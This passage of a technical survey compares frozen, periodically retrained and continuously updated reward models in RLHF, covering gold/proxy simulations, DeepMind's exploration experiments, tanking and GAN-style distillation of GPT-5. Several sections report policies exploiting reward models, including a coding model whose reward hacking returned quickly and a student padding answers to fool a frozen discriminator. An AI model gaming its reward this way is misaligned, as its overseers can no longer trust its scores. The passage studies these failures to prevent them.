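In the weekly loops at Anthropic and Meta, other things changed along with the reward model, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from retraining it. Wolf and colleagues simulated iterated RLHF instead. A gold reward model labels every comparison, so the labeling criteria stay the same in every round, and the gold model's scores show whether a policy has really improved.

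### The training loop

The setup extends the earlier single-round experiments with gold and proxy reward models to four rounds. The gold model has 7 billion parameters, and the main proxy has only 70 million. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), whose settings Wolf's team mostly reused, justifies this large difference on the grounds that human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture fully, and a small proxy has the same difficulty with a large gold model.

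The policy is a 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia family. Before the first round, it learns to follow instructions from demonstrations in AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. This starting point is the *supervised model*. Each round then has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model scores both responses, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred.
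3. A new proxy trains on the comparisons for five epochs. It always starts from the same small language model with a random output layer, so earlier rounds can influence it only through the data.
4. PPO trains a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps on a separate set of instructions.

The researchers usually ran each configuration with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they used both the proxy and the gold model to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

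The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so even a policy at a KL divergence of 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) lost just 0.02 points of reward. The number of training steps did much more than the penalty to limit how far the policies moved.

### Three choices between rounds

From the second round on, a developer can reuse or discard the comparisons, reward models and policies from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested several options for each.

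| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the new proxy | The newest 1,000; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample drawn equally from all rounds |
| Reward for the policy | The newest proxy's score; the average of all the proxies' scores; the lowest of their scores; the score of a single model with their averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | The supervised model; the previous round's final policy; a point between the previous round's start and end |

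Pooling makes each round of reward model training take more compute, since the data grows to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Averaging scores requires running every proxy on every response. Averaging parameters avoids this by merging the proxies into one network.

The last option for the policy also averages parameters. If $\theta^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta^{\text{end}}$ are the policy's parameters at the beginning and end of a round, the next round starts from

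$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k}=(1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}+\eta\,\theta^{\text{end}}_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the last policy, while $\eta=0$ returns to the supervised model every time.

### How the gap between proxy and gold changed

When comparisons were pooled and the policy restarted from the supervised model, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together each round. The gold score at a given KL divergence also rose, though the gains flattened after about three rounds. The rounds differed most for policies far from the supervised model. Beyond about 200 nats, first-round policies fell to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies stayed positive. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration.

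Pooling beat the other two ways of choosing data, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Its advantage probably came more from the number of comparisons than from their age. The fixed-size sample also mixed data from all four rounds, but it did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. In the straight-line example, old data stopped the policy from swinging back and forth, but in this simulation the policy did not swing even when the proxy trained only on the newest data.

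Fresh comparisons also helped when the training set stayed the same size. A fourth-round proxy trained on the newest 1,000 comparisons led to much less overoptimization than a first-round proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons from the supervised model. But the loop had used 4,000 labels by then, and Wolf and colleagues did not train a frozen proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model. Such a proxy might have achieved part of the improvement. In the earlier single-round experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the first-round proxy may have been an unusually weak baseline.

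Some of the benefit of retraining may not require new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to responses the current policy is likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's own text and led to a higher final reward, whereas ordinary PPO training stagnated early.

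With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the newest proxy alone, and neither matched pooling. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average scores can hide errors that matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. A proxy might agree with the gold model on average but misjudge the highest-scoring responses, which training makes more common. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores. They first scaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because a reward model that differs only in its scale or zero point ranks policies in the same order. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

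$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(g,g')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,g)].$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two random proxy scores, $g$ and $g'$ are two random gold scores, and $k$ measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel.

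For example, suppose the proxy gives half the responses a score of 1 and the other half −1. The gold model gives 90% of them a score of 1/3 and the remaining 10% a score of −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but only the gold scores show a small group of very bad responses. The squared MMD between the two sets is about 0.28.

In the simulation, the MMD first fell as the policy's text approached the proxy's training data, then rose again as the policy moved beyond it. This rise occurred in every round and was fastest in the first. The later proxies were therefore still unreliable far from their data, even though their average scores had moved close to the gold model's.

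MMD compares two collections of scores without checking which response received which score. If the gold scores are spread symmetrically around zero, a proxy that reverses the sign of every score has an MMD of zero, even though it ranks all the responses backwards. A low MMD is therefore weak evidence of a good proxy. In the final round, proxies trained only on the newest comparisons had a consistently low MMD, but pooling produced better policies.

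### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Whether the loop could recover from a bad round depended on the policy's starting point. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust option, and continuing from the previous policy was the worst. When training continued from the previous policy and the proxies were trained on the fixed-size sample of comparisons, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same sampling, the policy that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round.

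Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy: the policy's output had become too uniform. If all its responses to a prompt are nearly the same bad answer, even a perfect reward model has nothing better to reward. The KL penalty didn't pull the policy back either, because in each round it penalized divergence from that round's starting policy rather than from the supervised model.

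Starting from a point between the two policies worked better. The average gold score rose steadily over the rounds, but the seeds that had overoptimized most severely did not recover. The method did considerably better with the larger proxy, probably in part because each round left a less overoptimized policy for the next to build on. Wolf's team suggests that interpolation might eventually match or overtake restarting, which discards what the policy has learned.

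The comparison suggests that most of the lasting damage was in the policy, but it doesn't fully separate the policy's effect from the proxy's. The two configurations used the same rules for choosing data and rewards, but each policy also wrote the text its next proxy trained on. When a policy's two responses are nearly identical, comparing them gives the proxy little training signal. A cleaner test would use the proxy from a failed run to train a fresh copy of the supervised model. If that copy did well, the proxy would not be the problem.

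Such a swap can fail. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found in small control tasks that a reward function learned alongside one policy may be unable to train another from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran the same test on reward functions corrected using feedback, and new policies mostly learned well from them. Longer training helped in a simulated pandemic, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the original policy had.

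Restarting from the supervised model makes this test part of every round, since each new proxy has to guide a policy from the start. The policy first writes text like the supervised model's, then text like that of later policies. Pooled comparisons cover this whole range, while the newest ones mostly cover its end. This may be another reason pooling and restarting worked well together.

Continuing from the last policy isn't always harmful. OpenAI kept training its 2019 summarizers while repeatedly updating the reward model, and they did better than summarizers trained on offline data. In the simulation, the policy trained for 6,000 steps between updates, often far past the point where it performed best. A developer who wants to continue from the last policy therefore has a strong reason to stop each round early.

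A policy may also keep what it has learned about a flawed reward after it stops exploiting that reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that correcting the reward quickly suppressed visible reward hacking in a 14-billion-parameter coding model. When they restored the flawed reward, the hacking returned 7.5 times faster than it had first developed.

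### Did the loop go in circles?

Wolf and colleagues did not see good and bad rounds alternate, which would have happened if retraining had caused the kind of cycling seen in the straight-line example. The alternation would have been most visible when each proxy trained only on the newest comparisons. When the policy restarted from the supervised model, the fourth round was the best under all three data rules. Policies that continued from the previous round did badly and did not recover.

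This doesn't rule out a cycle in which the policy alternates between two exploits that lower the gold score by the same amount, because the gold curves would look flat. The published curves show each policy's scores only under its own proxy and the gold model. Scoring the policies from every round with the proxies from every round would help detect such a cycle. If a fourth-round policy scored much higher under the first proxy than under the gold model, it might have returned to an exploit that later proxies had learned to reject.

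The simulation also doesn't show whether the overoptimization in later rounds came from new exploits or from old ones that survived retraining. New exploits are plausible, since Baldo and colleagues saw mostly new bad habits after retraining their counseling reward model. In another experiment, they kept the original reward model but trained the policy on conversations of several turns instead of single replies. Some of the old habits came back, such as asking several questions at once. The habits thus seem to depend more on the reward model's weaknesses than on the form of the training. But Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once, so their results can't show whether a third reward model would bring back the first set of habits.

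New exploits are less worrying if each does less harm than the last. That is roughly what happened in the simulation, where the gold scores fell less in later rounds. It did not happen in the counseling experiment, perhaps because the counseling team could only penalize the habits on its list when labeling new pairs, whereas the gold model scored all the new responses by the true standard.

### When retraining might reinforce errors

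Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make a judge's errors worse. Ordinary policy training treats the current judge as fixed, although the policy's responses will become training data for the next one. They calculate how the reward should change if the policy takes this effect into account. In a simplified version, where the judge learns to predict the true quality $U$ directly, the correction is proportional to

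$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first factor is how much the judge overrates the response, and the second is how much training on that response would change its score. The policy therefore loses reward for responses that the next judge is likely to score lower.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a policy that chooses points in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality is highest at a single point. The judge was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent samples. Under ordinary retraining, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away. With the correction, it reached that point and stayed there. Increasing the judge's capacity also improved ordinary retraining substantially, which agrees with the straight-line example.

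The evidence from language models is weaker. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for 500 iterations against a judge that could update only its output layer. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the corrected version won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But that version had access to the simulated labeler's true preferences when it selected responses. A practical version, which estimated the correction from the difference between the last two judges, won 55%, and nearly half of all comparisons were ties. The experiment had no frozen judge, so the results don't show that retraining made the judge worse.

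The practical version could also cause instability if the policy moves too far in each round. It lowers a score further when that score has just fallen, which is the opposite of averaging old and new judges. Suppose the policy in the straight-line example follows the newest slope plus $\gamma$ times its latest change. With $\beta=4$, ordinary retraining converges, but any $\gamma$ above 0.5 makes it diverge.

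### From the simulation to real training

The labels in Wolf and colleagues' simulation were more reliable than human labels. The gold model labels consistently, without errors from fatigue or carelessness, and it marks an exploit down whenever it gives the response a low score. Human labelers may reward an exploit, as OpenAI's seem to have done with copied sentences. The simulation therefore shows what the retraining loop can do when the new labels correct the reward model's mistakes.

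The models were also small, perhaps because each seed of each configuration took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus another 18 hours for gold scoring. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in the earlier single-round experiments, but much more capable policies might find exploits that a 410-million-parameter model can't.

Four rounds are enough to show the fast oscillation in the straight-line example, which appears by the second round. They could miss a slower cycle like the one in the Dirac-GAN, where the judge lagged behind the policy. Wolf's team trained each new proxy for five epochs before updating the policy again, which largely removes that lag. Their results therefore support periodic retraining with a well-trained judge, but provide little evidence about a judge that takes a small training step after every policy update.

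## Frozen, periodic and continuous training compared on the same number of labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the case that Wolf's simulation left open, a reward model that takes a small training step every time the policy does. They ran this reward model, a frozen one and a periodically retrained one in the same pipeline, and compared the policies after equal numbers of labels.

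The policy and the reward model are both built on Gemma 9B, an open-weight model. A simulator built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stands in for human labelers and picks the better of two responses. The 200,000 training prompts are split into batches of 64, so a full pass with one comparison per prompt takes 3,125 batches and produces 200,000 labels.

The frozen arm is basic RLHF, which Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF. The periodic arm refits after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The continuous arm updates both models after every batch. The outcome is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the simulator prefers the trained policy's response to a baseline policy's.

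### One step of continuous training

Each step of the continuous algorithm uses 64 new labels:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulator compares one pair of responses per prompt.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The updated reward model scores the responses. The policy trains on the pair that the simulator compared and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
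5. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts, which get no labels. It trains on the highest and lowest scorers and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

The policy update is a variant of the plain policy gradient that uses every pair in both orders, so each response gets its own reinforcement signal. A penalty keeps the policy near an *anchor*, a model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's.

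The policy trains on about 256 pairs for every 64 labels, and the simulator's choices affect it only through the reward model. An error in the reward model can therefore affect training on many responses that the simulator has not compared, though the next labels arrive one step later.

The anchor follows the policy, much as the KL reference does in the iterated variant in *DeepSeekMath*, so it limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. If the policy drifts somewhere bad and stays there, the anchor eventually ends up there too.

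### Asking about the pairs that divide the ensemble

The fourth arm also updates continuously, but it chooses which pairs to label. Its reward model is an *epistemic neural network*, a network that represents its own uncertainty. Besides the main score, it has 100 pairs of small networks that all take the same internal features as input. One network in each pair keeps its random initial weights, and the other learns from the labels to correct for it. Where labels are plentiful, these corrections bring the 100 versions of the score into agreement. Elsewhere, the scores still differ because of the random weights. The added networks increase the model's parameter count by well under 5%.

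For each prompt, the algorithm calculates how much the predicted win probability varies across the 100 versions for each of the 120 possible pairs of its sixteen responses. It sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator. If half the versions give the first response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If every version gives it 50%, the variance is zero. The outcome is just as hard to predict, but another label would add little information because every version already rates the responses as equally good.

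In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Choosing informative pairs helps even when the policy isn't trained at the same time. An earlier paper from the same team, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), updated the reward model but not the language model, and also reached high performance with far fewer queries. Its best method used an epistemic neural network with *double Thompson sampling*, which picks the responses that score highest under randomly drawn versions of the reward model.

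### A tenfold saving in labels

The frozen arm's win rate improved with more labels, but the other arms did much better. The uncertainty-guided arm did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate the frozen arm reached with 200,000. The periodic arm collects more labels than that before its first refit.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a reward model can change at every step without ruining the policy. The reward was a "moving target" in the first sense, but the labels still described quality, and the simulator's standards stayed the same.

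The tenfold figure reflects more than the training schedule. It compares the frozen arm with the uncertainty-guided arm, which learns continuously but also selects which comparisons to label. The uncertainty-guided arm also computes its main score with a network with two hidden layers, where the other arms use a single linear layer. The plain continuous arm is a better test of timing, and it also beat the frozen arm. But its reward model both receives fresh data and keeps being updated, so the result doesn't separate those two effects. A reward model trained once on 20,000 comparisons of the final policy's responses would have relevant data without continual updates.

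The periodic arm uses only one refit interval. Refitting every 50 batches might give most of the benefit of continuous updating and would leave time to check labels. That matters outside a simulation, because live labeling made OpenAI's 2019 experiments hard to manage. A simulator returns labels immediately, but a continuous run with 20,000 human labels would have to pause for them more than 300 times.

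Like a gold reward model, the simulator supplies both the labels and the evaluation. If it overrates confident answers, for example, the arm that learns to produce them fastest will get the highest win rate. More informative queries could speed up the learning of such biases too. A final comparison by people, or by a model unrelated to the simulator, would show how much of the gain is real.

### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

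Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the frozen and uncertainty-guided arms with curves of the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses disappear. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of labels the frozen arm would need to catch up. The saving then grows in proportion to $n^{b/b_0-1}$, where $b_0$ is the frozen arm's exponent.

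A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times $b_0$. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The prediction also extends the frozen arm's curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment. Because the formula can only rise toward 100%, it cannot represent a policy that gets worse with more training, as had happened with earlier online algorithms.

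### Tanking and the affirmative nudge

Those algorithms improved for some number of batches and then got worse. Asghari and colleagues call this *tanking* and say it is common in RLHF. They prevented it by adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every reinforcement signal.

Suppose the better response in a pair has the signal $s$ and the worse one $-s$. With the nudge, the pair's contribution to the policy update becomes

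$$(s+\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{better}})-(s-\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{worse}}).$$

The policy now learns more from the better response than from the worse one. If the judge scores the two almost equally, so that $s$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, both become more likely. This reinforces what the policy already does instead of training it on a difference that may be noise.

It is surprising that the nudge, a constant added to every signal, has any effect. For responses drawn at random from the current policy, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is exactly zero because probabilities add up to one, so the constant cancels out on average. The responses here are fresh, but most of those used for training aren't random, because the algorithm picks the highest and lowest scorers out of sixteen. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are good, 80% middling and 10% bad. The best of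 sixteen is good 81% of the time and the worst is bad equally often, so only about 19% of the selected responses are middling. The nudge then pulls the policy slightly toward both extremes, while the main signal favors the good one. This may help preserve variety, though Asghari and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

### The same collapse with fixed rewards

The nudge changes the policy update but not the reward model's training, so the policy update is a plausible cause. Research on fixed rewards supports this. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied policies that train on text from another source, such as an outdated copy of themselves. They subtracted a baseline $V$ from each reward, and lowering $V$ has the same effect as adding a positive constant to the reward.

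A tabular policy provably improves and keeps a range of responses if $V$ is below the average reward of the training samples. If $V$ equals or exceeds that average, the policy typically collapses onto a single response, which may not be the best.

For example, suppose the training samples contain three responses:

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | |
| Share of the training samples | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.52 |
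| Final policy, $V=0.52$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Final policy, $V=0.32$ | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.73 |

With $V$ at the average, the policy settles on B because B was common in the samples, and the best response, A, disappears. Lowering $V$ by 0.2 keeps A available for later rounds to build on, but a very low baseline makes the policy improve slowly. Arnal and colleagues tested the same idea on Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models trained on reasoning tasks, and again found that a conservative, low baseline was the right choice for old samples.

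*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains how the damage can arise. When a policy learns from another model's bad responses, the updates keep lowering their probability without limit, even after they have become rare, and eventually the policy degenerates. When a policy trains on its own samples, this effect weakens as bad responses become rare, because they also appear less often in the training data.

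With fresh samples, overoptimization against a frozen reward model can look much like tanking. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model against an already trained reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, then learned to favor the top two and avoid the bottom two, which is close to the update that Asghari and colleagues use. The policy learned fastest from both pairs together, but midway through training it began to exploit the reward model, and its win rate against the original Gemma model, as judged by GPT-4, fell. Training on the top two alone was stable with or without a KL penalty, while training on the bottom two alone was stable only with a sufficiently strong one.

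### What the repair leaves undecided

With the nudge, the continuous training arm stopped collapsing even though its reward model kept changing. A changing reward model is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The repaired text GANs supported the same conclusion for discriminators.

The judge may still have contributed to the runs that failed. A KL penalty also acts only on the policy, yet it limits the harm from a judge's mistakes, and the nudge may do the same. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that adding a constant to the signals has the same effect as adding a term that makes the policy imitate its training samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives a similar term. Under Cao and colleagues' assumptions, which include a KL penalty and a fixed set of samples, training with the added constant is equivalent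 to training against the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the data. The policy then gains little by moving to responses for which there is little data. On this reading, the nudge could prevent failures by discouraging the policy from exploiting a judge that overrates unfamiliar text, whether that judge is frozen or still being trained.

Another possible explanation is the feedback loop that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which retraining strengthens the reward model's errors. It is less plausible here because the loop mainly affects reward models that are too simple, and this one is as large as the policy. However, a large reward model trained on few labels can still be wrong.

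The missing ablation would train without the nudge and split the run into two branches shortly before performance collapses. The reward model would keep training in one branch and stay frozen in the other. Both branches would start with the same policy and reward model, so any later difference between them must come from the reward model's updates.

| Main cause of tanking | Branch with a frozen judge | Branch with a learning judge |
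|---|---|---|
| The policy update itself | Tanks | Tanks |
| Exploitation of the judge's existing errors | Tanks | Tanks later or not at all |
| Changes in the judge | Tanks later or not at all | Tanks |

Repeating both branches with the nudge would show whether it also helps against a frozen judge. If it does, ordinary RLHF might gain some of the continuous arm's advantage without retraining the judge.

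An easier check is to score responses from before and after the decline with the same saved reward model. If it scores the later responses higher but the simulator scores them lower, the policy is exploiting the reward model. If both score them lower, the saved model detects the decline, and the fault more likely lies in the policy update or in changes to the reward model since that copy was saved.

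## Distilling GPT-5 with a discriminator that keeps learning

DeepMind's experiments did not directly compare a frozen judge with one that keeps learning under otherwise identical training. Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Microsoft while developing GAD, but their judge was a discriminator, so the result is harder to apply to RLHF.

GAD is a method for *black-box distillation*, in which a small model (the student) learns from the answers of a larger one (the teacher) without access to the teacher's token probabilities. The teacher here was GPT-5-Chat. The usual method, sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, which leads to the same exposure bias that text GANs were meant to remove.

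### How the student and the discriminator train

GAD's objective is

$$\max_{G}\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,G(x))\big)\big],$$

where $y_T$ is GPT-5's answer to the prompt $x$ and $G(x)$ is the student's. The discriminator $D$ lowers this loss by scoring GPT-5's answer above the student's, and the student raises it by writing answers that score higher. Training has four steps:

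1. GPT-5-Chat answers 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These answers serve as the reference throughout.
2. A copy of the student with an extra output layer becomes the discriminator and trains alone for 10 steps.
3. In a joint warm-up of one epoch, the student learns to imitate GPT-5's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart.
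4. For two more epochs, the student and the discriminator take turns. The student writes eight responses per prompt and takes a GRPO step with the discriminator's scores as rewards. The discriminator then takes a step on the same responses.

With 256 prompts per batch, this comes to about 2,400 steps, about 1,600 of them adversarial. The KL coefficient is 0.001, as low as in Anthropic's early RLHF.

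### Matching GPT-5's score

To evaluate the students, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own answer to each test prompt, then grade that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. A model's score is its grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means it tied with GPT-4o. The table shows the results on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts.

| Student | Before distillation | SeqKD | GAD | Average length after GAD, in tokens |
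|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter student. The student also outscored its teacher by 0.6 to 1.7 points on three other sets of prompts. Human annotators compared GAD's answers with those of SeqKD and the original models. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

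A perfect imitator would only tie with its teacher, so the student must have learned something other than exact imitation. Part of the difference may be length. On LMSYS, GPT-5's answers averaged 329 tokens and the 14-billion-parameter student's averaged 322 before distillation, but GAD raised the student's average to 439 even though the discriminator kept learning. If GPT-4o favors longer answers, some of the gain reflects that preference. Ye and colleagues say that GAD preserves the original model's length distribution, which is roughly true on some of the other test sets but not on LMSYS.

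The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. The best of about 30 checkpoints will tend to look better than a typical one. The length rule also suggests that some checkpoints produced answers that were too long.

### What the warm-up and the loss contribute

Most changes to the recipe cost about a point or more, as the LMSYS scores below show.

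| Change | Student | Score after the change | Full GAD | SeqKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up for the student | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| Cross-entropy loss | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 47.5 |
| 7B discriminator instead of 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.8 | 48.9 | 47.5 |
| 14B discriminator instead of 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 |

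Without its own warm-up, the discriminator provides too little useful feedback to a student that already imitates GPT-5, and adversarial training adds nothing. Skipping the student's warm-up makes it too easy for the discriminator to tell the student's responses from GPT-5's, much as SeqGAN's discriminator could when the generator had only short pretraining.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, saw a more extreme version of the second problem. They used a similar co-trained discriminator to prepare an image-reasoning model for reinforcement learning. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the final model averaged 66.2% on seven benchmarks. Without it, the discriminator could easily tell the model's answers from the reference answers, the model's output degenerated, and the average was 49.4%. In the successful run, the gap between the scores of reference and model answers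 rose at first and then settled. It remained stable when they extended training from 500 to 900 steps, even though they used no KL penalty.

The cross-entropy loss used in earlier GANs trains the discriminator to classify each answer separately as real or generated. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers that share a prompt. That may suit GRPO better, since GRPO also ignores score differences between prompts.

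### The frozen discriminator and the 1,300-token answers

To test a frozen judge for comparison, Ye and colleagues first trained a student on GPT-5's answers for one epoch, then paused its training. They trained a discriminator for two epochs to tell this student's answers from GPT-5's, froze the discriminator, and resumed training the student against it.

After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the frozen discriminator. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times GPT-5's average and close to the 1,536-token limit. The student trained with ordinary GAD did not do this. The paper describes ordinary GAD training as stable for thousands of steps, though the stated schedule includes only about 1,600 adversarial steps.

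This is strong evidence that GAD's discriminator has to keep learning. The closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective helps explain why. Suppose the frozen discriminator is ideal, so that its score is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to that of the student it trained on, $\pi_0$. If the KL penalty is also measured from $\pi_0$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

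With $\beta=1$, this is exactly the teacher's distribution $\tau$. With a smaller $\beta$, the student overshoots. If the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the original student 20%, the optimal student gives it 98% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and practically always at $\beta=0.001$. A discriminator that kept learning would start to lower A's score once the student gave A more often than the teacher does, but a frozen one keeps rewarding it.

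The same calculation suggests how answers could grow so long. Suppose both models' answer lengths follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the student's answers average 10 tokens fewer than the teacher's. The ideal discriminator's score then rises linearly with length, and the optimal average length is the student's original average plus $10/\beta$ tokens. At $\beta=0.001$, that adds 10,000 tokens, which is far over the limit. GRPO's normalization changes the figure but not the direction. In the main experiment, four of the five SeqKD students wrote answers that averaged 9 to 11 tokens shorter than GPT-5's. Nobody has tested whether this small difference caused the answers to grow so long.

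### How far the comparison carries over to RLHF

An ideal reward model would not fail this way. If labelers dislike rambling, it would give a 1,300-token answer a low score no matter which policy wrote it. The frozen discriminator learned only what distinguished GPT-5 from one particular student. Its training data had no answers that were less like GPT-5's because they were too long. Even a perfect fit to its labels would have become wrong as the student changed.

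Real reward models also have limited training data, so part of the lesson applies to them. The policies in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments also left the region where the frozen reward model was accurate, and their true quality eventually fell. But those policies usually improved first, and larger reward models or more comparisons delayed the decline. In GAD, a larger discriminator or more answers from the same student would only give a more precise model of that student.

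The two runs also differed in both the discriminator's training data and when it was trained. GAD's discriminator trained on answers from every stage of the student's training, while the frozen one trained on answers from a single stage. A useful third run would freeze the discriminator from the end of a GAD run and train a fresh copy of the warmed-up student against it. If that worked, varied data might be enough. If the student again wrote ever longer answers, the discriminator would probably have to keep learning.

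A fixed set of source labels can still teach a student well if the student doesn't search for text that a judge scores too highly. *SODA* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) paired each GPT-5 answer with an answer the student had written before any distillation. After a short warm-up on GPT-5's answers, the student trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate judge and no new samples during training. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average, though the GAD scores came from the original GAD paper rather than a new run. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 on eight H100 GPUs.

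Updating the student's side of the pairs made SODA worse. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, the score fell from 49.2 with the original answers to 48.5 when the team resampled them at step 100, and to 47.8 at step 200. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the student's newer answers no longer being clearly worse than GPT-5's, which weakened the contrast. Fresh data was essential for a discriminator whose rewards the student was trained to maximize, but it weakened the training signal in DPO.

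### Replaying the student's earlier answers

Ma and colleagues at Meta treat GAD's constantly changing discriminator as a weakness. GAD trains the discriminator only on the student's latest answers, so when a mistake is missing from those answers, GAD stops training the discriminator on it, even if the student could easily make it again.

The paper's remedy is a form of replay. The discriminator keeps a pool of 4,096 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, GPT-5's answer and an earlier answer from the student. The paper calls the stored student answers *persistent negatives*. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this pool. The stored comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra work. The student still trains only on new answers.

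The ideal discriminator now compares the teacher with a mixture of the current student and its recent past. The paper's example uses the 80/20 teacher and 20/80 student from the density-ratio derivation. Without replay, A scores 2.77 above B. Suppose the pool is split evenly between A and B. The mixture then contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap becomes

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.65}\approx 2.01.$$

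In this case, replay keeps the scores in the same order but makes the discriminator react less strongly to the current student. With only two kinds of answer, this would not change the student's training, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Replay affects training when it changes the order of the scores, or when there are more than two kinds of answer and it changes some gaps between scores more than others.

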